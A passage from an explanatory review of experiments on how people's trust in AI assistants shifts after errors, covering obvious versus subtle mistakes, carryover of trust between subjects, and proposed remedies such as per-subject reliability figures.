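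If participants did learn the pattern, it might not show in the average bid. A person who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included both, so the changes would partly cancel out. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the errors are random or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. That would be closer to the experience of most chatbot users, who see one odd mistake and have no pattern to learn from.

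The type of task probably mattered too. A three-box diagram is easier to draw than a seven-box one, but failing to draw it does not look absurd the way the car-wash answer does. Participants also saw the tool's error rate, such as 30%, before they bid, so they had less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistakes it had made.

Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams did bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. This fits the idea that people with the least information about AI rely most on what they know about humans. But Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the same group showed no clear effect after one or three errors, so the result needs another test.

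### Which misses people forgive

Müller separated how obvious an error is from how much harm it could do. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants judged a simulated AI that was supposed to mark every person near a railway track. They rated its performance on each sequence of ten images from 0 to 100. Some of the people it missed were in plain sight, while others were tiny, partly hidden or in an unusual posture.

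| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 54 |

The AI lost about 29 points for missing anyone at all and another 12, less than half as much, if the miss was obvious. The penalty was smaller when it missed somebody in only two of the ten images than in three or more, but beyond three the number hardly mattered.

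Danger made a larger difference. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, participants gave it an average of 36 points if the person was on the track close to the train, and 82 if the person was far away and off the track. Müller had told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger, but they still scored it lower when the missed person was in danger. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, each with 33 new participants.

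Obvious misses differed from less obvious ones in two other ways, which makes the penalty for them harder to interpret. A person who is hard to see is often far away, so the train has more time to brake. Obvious misses also tended to come later in a sequence, after the AI had detected the person and then lost them. Participants may have been reacting to the greater danger or to the AI's inconsistency, rather than to how easily they could have spotted the person themselves.

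Obvious errors affected overall impressions more than judgments of individual images. Participants rated each of the ten images before rating the whole sequence. When the AI missed someone hard to see, the overall rating was 8 points below the average of the individual ratings. When it missed someone in plain sight, the gap was 15 points. A chatbot user may similarly let the memory of the car wash outweigh months of mostly good answers.

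## What users carry from one subject to the next

The people who rated Müller's railway system or predicted ChatGPT's math results saw an AI do only one kind of task. Chatbot users switch between subjects, sometimes within a minute, and take their opinion of the chatbot with them. *Carryover* is how much a belief about a system's reliability in one subject shifts the belief about its reliability in the next. Several experiments have measured it, so we can check whether people carry over more or less than the correlations between models' scores would justify.

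### An AI partner with one general ability

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and their partner's. The partner was either another person or an AI, and better estimates of the partner's score earned a larger bonus. Two thirds of the participants then saw both true scores, and the rest never saw any.

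The researchers used the five best and five worst performers in a pilot study as the human partners, then chose language models with similar accuracy in each topic. Someone who judged the partners by their scores alone should have formed the same opinion of both groups.

Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 of a question above equally accurate people.

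Participants noticed that partners were stronger in some topics than in others. But their estimates for the four topics were much more closely correlated when the partner was an AI, although the true correlations were similar. For example, participants initially underestimated the weaker AI partners in math and video games. After the first round of scores, they still lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including these two. In the last round, their estimates still clustered too closely around the AI's overall average.

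Some of this may be reasonable as a starting point, because real language models' scores in different subjects have a correlation of about 0.7. The AI partner was also unusual in that the researchers picked a model for each topic, so its scores in art history and math could come from different programs. Participants who expected one program with one general level of ability were wrong about this partner, but they may be right about ordinary chatbots.

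Not every estimate should have reached the true score, either. Before the last round, participants had seen 36 marked answers in each topic. Someone whose starting belief carried as much weight as 20 marked answers should have moved 64% of the way toward the partner's record. It is harder to justify lowering an estimate for math after the partner did better at math than expected, though someone who believed strongly enough that a single ability underlies all topics would do so.

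### One answer, then a different question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects as different as law, business, literature and math.

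In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change. To study the ones that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find question pairs more likely to produce a change. The 18,972 judgments they collected include many more changes than random pairs would have given.

People generalized in predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler method, which used only whether the model's answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task, was correct 69% of the time. So the content of the questions mattered as well as the task they belonged to.

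Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change someone's belief about the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on pairs that the researchers selected for changes in belief. In one prediction that resembles the car-wash case, a right answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

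Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. A model scored well if people expected it to succeed on the questions it got right and to fail on the ones it got wrong. For a user who relies on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379, below even the far weaker Alpaca at 0.392. The researchers concluded that large models give people false confidence. For example, people who saw one model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

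The difference between those last two scores is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. GPT-4's score means people would give its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's. The measure also adjusts for how often each model errs, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people find GPT-4's failures slightly harder to predict, not that they would be safer using Alpaca.

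### Three tasks in a row

Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people three tasks each, on grammar, travel and pictures, in random order. Each task had ten questions. The simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next question right.

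Participants partly carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's typically began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. A belief 10 points higher also went with about 20% higher odds of letting the assistant answer.

Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have, given how firm their starting beliefs were. Some of this shortfall may be an artifact, because careless answers to the hypothetical questions that measured firmness would also lower the figure.

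A user who learns slowly won't necessarily need more correct answers to regain trust in a chatbot after a mistake. In the earlier example, where the starting belief was worth 20 observations, nine correct answers about errands made up for one error. The number stays at about nine if the user reacts half as strongly to both errors and correct answers, but rises to about 22 if only the reaction to correct answers is halved.

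### How small changes add up

Single answers rarely changed anyone's mind in one of these studies, while opinions clearly spread between subjects in the other two. These findings can both be right, because one answer should not change an opinion much. In the earlier example, an error about errands lowered expected reliability on leases by 0.9 to 3 points, depending on the correlation. A person who thinks in round numbers might well report no change.

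A run of answers has a larger effect than a single answer. Suppose a user expects the assistant to be right about grammar 70% of the time, gives that expectation the same weight as ten observed answers, and then sees it get three out of ten right. The user should now expect it to be right 50% of the time. If three tenths of that 20-point drop carries over, the user's expectation for the next task starts 6 points lower, which is enough to notice.

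The results are also compatible for another reason. Suppose one person always gives AI an 80% chance of being right and another always gives it 50%. Each person's estimate would be the same before and after every change of task, so a researcher comparing the two people would find complete carryover, even though neither had learned anything. Differences in optimism could also explain some of the correlation that Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found between topics.

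### How much should carry over

Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational, which is correct only if the assistant's reliabilities in the three tasks are independent. When they are not, the updating formula gives a target. Dividing the drop in subject B after an error in A by the drop in A itself gives the share that should carry over:

**Warranted carryover = r × sB / sA**

For a user who is equally unsure about both subjects, sA equals sB, so this share is the correlation r. The table compares it with the two main estimates from the experiment.

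| | Change in the next subject for each 10-point change in belief |
|---|---|
| Warranted for an unknown model (correlation of about 0.7) | 7 points |
| Warranted when the user knows the model's age or size (0.5 to 0.7) | 5 to 7 points |
| Warranted when the user knows it is one of the best current models (0.2 in the earlier example) | 2 points |
| Measured, ignoring differences in participants' general optimism | 4.3 points |
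| Measured, partly allowing for those differences | 3.0 points |

The participants knew nothing about the assistant's test results, so the first row seems to apply to them. By that standard, the error should have lowered their trust on other subjects more than it did. A user who knew that the assistant ran on a leading model should have lost less trust on those subjects than the participants did.

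The comparison is rough, partly because the two sets of figures describe different systems. The correlations come from real models tested on whole benchmarks, whereas the researchers fixed this assistant's accuracy in advance. Participants could only use their experience with other systems to guess how its abilities were related, and those systems may have been better or worse than the ones in the benchmark studies.

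Optimism about AI is a bigger problem because it makes the measured carryover look larger than it is. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation began each task expecting about 8 points more accuracy. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover fell to 0.4 points for every 10, too little to distinguish from zero.

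That last estimate is probably too low. It compares how much a person's final belief changed from the first task to the second with how much their starting belief changed from the second to the third. Someone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief would probably end it high too. That makes the change in final beliefs larger and the change in starting beliefs smaller, which hides some of the carryover.

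### The effect of what people actually saw

The tasks came in random order, which allows a cleaner test. Some participants did the travel task just after the grammar task, where the assistant had mostly failed, and others did it just after the picture task, where it had mostly succeeded. General optimism can't explain a difference between these two groups, because participants were assigned to them at random.

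In their appendix, Biswas and colleagues report that each point of accuracy in the previous task raised users' starting belief in the next by 0.088 points. Users coming from the picture task therefore began about 5 points higher than those coming from the grammar task, although the assistant had been 60 points more accurate on the picture task. If beliefs affect choices as strongly as the overall results suggest, those 5 points would change the chance of relying on the assistant by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

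The effect of 0.088 is too small if it is below the warranted effect, which has to account for ten answers being only partial evidence of how good the assistant is at the previous task. The table shows how much each additional point of accuracy over ten answers should raise the user's starting belief in the next task, if the user is equally unsure about both tasks.

| Correlation between tasks | Starting belief worth 5 observations | Worth 10 | Worth 20 |
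|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The measured effect fits the bottom row. People reacted about as much as they should have if they already knew the assistant ran on one of the best models, but too little if they knew nothing about it.

The experiment's design may make the effect look smaller than it was. By the third task, every participant had seen both of the other tasks, and only the order differed. Someone who gave all the earlier answers equal weight should have started the third task with the same belief in either order. If participants did this, the whole effect came from the second task, where it would have been about 0.18. That is still below every figure in the top row, but within the range of the middle row.

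Slow learning also accounts for part of the shortfall. If the starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations, a rational user would move half a point for each point of accuracy in the first task. A user learning at half speed would move a quarter of a point, and 0.088 is about a third of that. So the participants may have learned too little in the first task, even if they carried over a fair share of what they did learn.

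### When both records are in view

People can still overreact, especially when they have good evidence about each task separately. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to act as farmers and predict how much water two made-up crops needed. The task was easy for one crop, because participants received a hint about which weather figures mattered, and hard for the other, which came with no hint.

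Participants studied 20 examples of the AI's predictions for each crop, along with a graph of its errors, and then made ten practice predictions with feedback. For the ten rounds in which they could earn money, they decided separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

Some participants had an AI that was as accurate as possible on both crops. Others had one that was just as accurate on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. The second group used the AI less for the easy crop too, in 35% of rounds compared with the first group's 46% in one setting, and 41% compared with 52% in another. Using it less made their answers less accurate, because their own predictions for the easy crop were off by about 8 or 9 units on average, and the AI's by about 3.

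Participants had already seen 30 examples of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop, so very little carryover was justified. The four-gauge drone experiment found a similar overreaction.

In one of the two settings, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy one. They still used it less on the easy crop, and rated the system less reliable and less trustworthy overall. General distrust may therefore affect how much people use an AI for a task even when their estimate of its accuracy on that task stays about the same.

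By contrast, participants sometimes used the AI *more* for the hard crop when it made errors on the easy one, which they could handle themselves. Perhaps they saw an AI that was good at only the hard crop as a specialist. This result counts against the idea that mistakes on easy tasks damage trust the most, but the AI's errors here were inaccurate numbers, which look much less absurd than the car-wash answer.

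*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) found carryover with a real language model. Bilingual writers used an AI assistant to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in Spanish and one in English. Those who began with Spanish, in which the assistant was weaker, later used it less for English. The researchers consider this a mistake, but a model's abilities in two languages are probably correlated, so some caution was reasonable. The advertisements raised about the same amount of money whichever language came first, so using the assistant less did no measurable harm.

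### Errors that users never notice

In most of these experiments, participants learned which answers were right, but chatbot users often don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model, one at a time, and could then change their answers. The questions came from a set that mixed physics, probability, logic and general facts. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth tested whether the model's record affected how much people relied on it.

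Participants were more careful with a consistently wrong model only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

Users can spot glaring blunders without help, unlike most other errors, so these blunders may influence trust far more than their number justifies. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of lease questions wrong and makes an obvious mistake in 1% of its answers about errands. A user who cannot check the lease answers will notice only the errand mistakes, even though the chatbot is wrong ten times as often about leases. That user may distrust it on errands and trust it on leases, when the opposite would be more sensible.

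Reactions also vary widely among people. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of those reporting a significant loss had apparently not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. A large drop was reasonable for them because that example revealed a whole type of failure. People who already expected such errors had much less to learn from another one.

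### One blunder, then a new subject

The most direct test would have people use a chatbot, show some of them a single glaring blunder, and then measure how much they rely on the chatbot in another subject. None of these experiments did exactly that. Vafa and colleagues came closest, but they used benchmark questions and measured beliefs about an unnamed model.

The other results allow a rough estimate of how much one error lowers trust on another subject. In the worked example, an error about errands should lower expected reliability on errands by 4.3 points. If people adjust half as much as they should, and 30% of that change carries over, expected reliability on leases falls by about 0.6 points. An absurd error might have a larger effect. Parents who saw Dewey make unreasonable mistakes lowered their expectations 80% more than those who saw reasonable ones, and the same increase here would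 make the drop about 1.2 points.

The warranted drop was 3 points for a correlation of 0.7 and 0.9 points for a correlation of 0.2. By this estimate, the average person underreacts to one blunder from an unknown chatbot and reacts about the right amount to one from a chatbot they know to be good. But an average drop of about 1 point could come from many people who ignore the mistake and a few who stop trusting the chatbot altogether. Those few would be overreacting unless the blunder revealed a fault that affects many subjects.

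### Showing reliability for each subject

Biswas and colleagues suggest that chatbots display reliability figures for each subject, or a running record such as how many of a session's factual answers have passed a check. They tested neither idea. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to think such figures would be useful. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

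A user who has a trustworthy accuracy figure for an AI's answers about leases should give almost no weight to its blunder about errands, but people may not use such figures fully. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could open a graph of the AI's errors for each crop at any time during practice, yet its failures on one crop still affected how they used it on the other. Every participant had the graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the carryover would have been worse without them.

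Confidence scores for individual answers have a related weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which such scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If a hundred answers each carry a score of 80%, about 20 are wrong, and users cannot tell which from the scores. Similarly, a figure for a whole subject would help a user decide whether to consult the chatbot about leases at all, but not whether to believe a particular answer about a deposit.

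Another remedy is to tailor the assistant's responses to how much the user trusts it. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered questions with help from the language model LLaMA-3.1. Users with low trust saw an argument for the model's answer, and users with high trust saw an argument for a different one. Under-reliance among users with low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance among users with high trust fell from 56% to 42%. This could help someone who had lost too much trust after a blunder. However, the assistant in the experiment had access to each user's trust level, which an ordinary chatbot would have to ask about or infer.

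In earlier experiments, giving systems separate voices or presenting them as less human-like also changed how people generalized, but neither shows users how accurate a system is in each subject. Researchers could easily test reliability figures directly by repeating the grammar, travel and picture tasks, showing half the participants the assistant's accuracy before each one, and comparing how much the two groups carry over from one task to the next.
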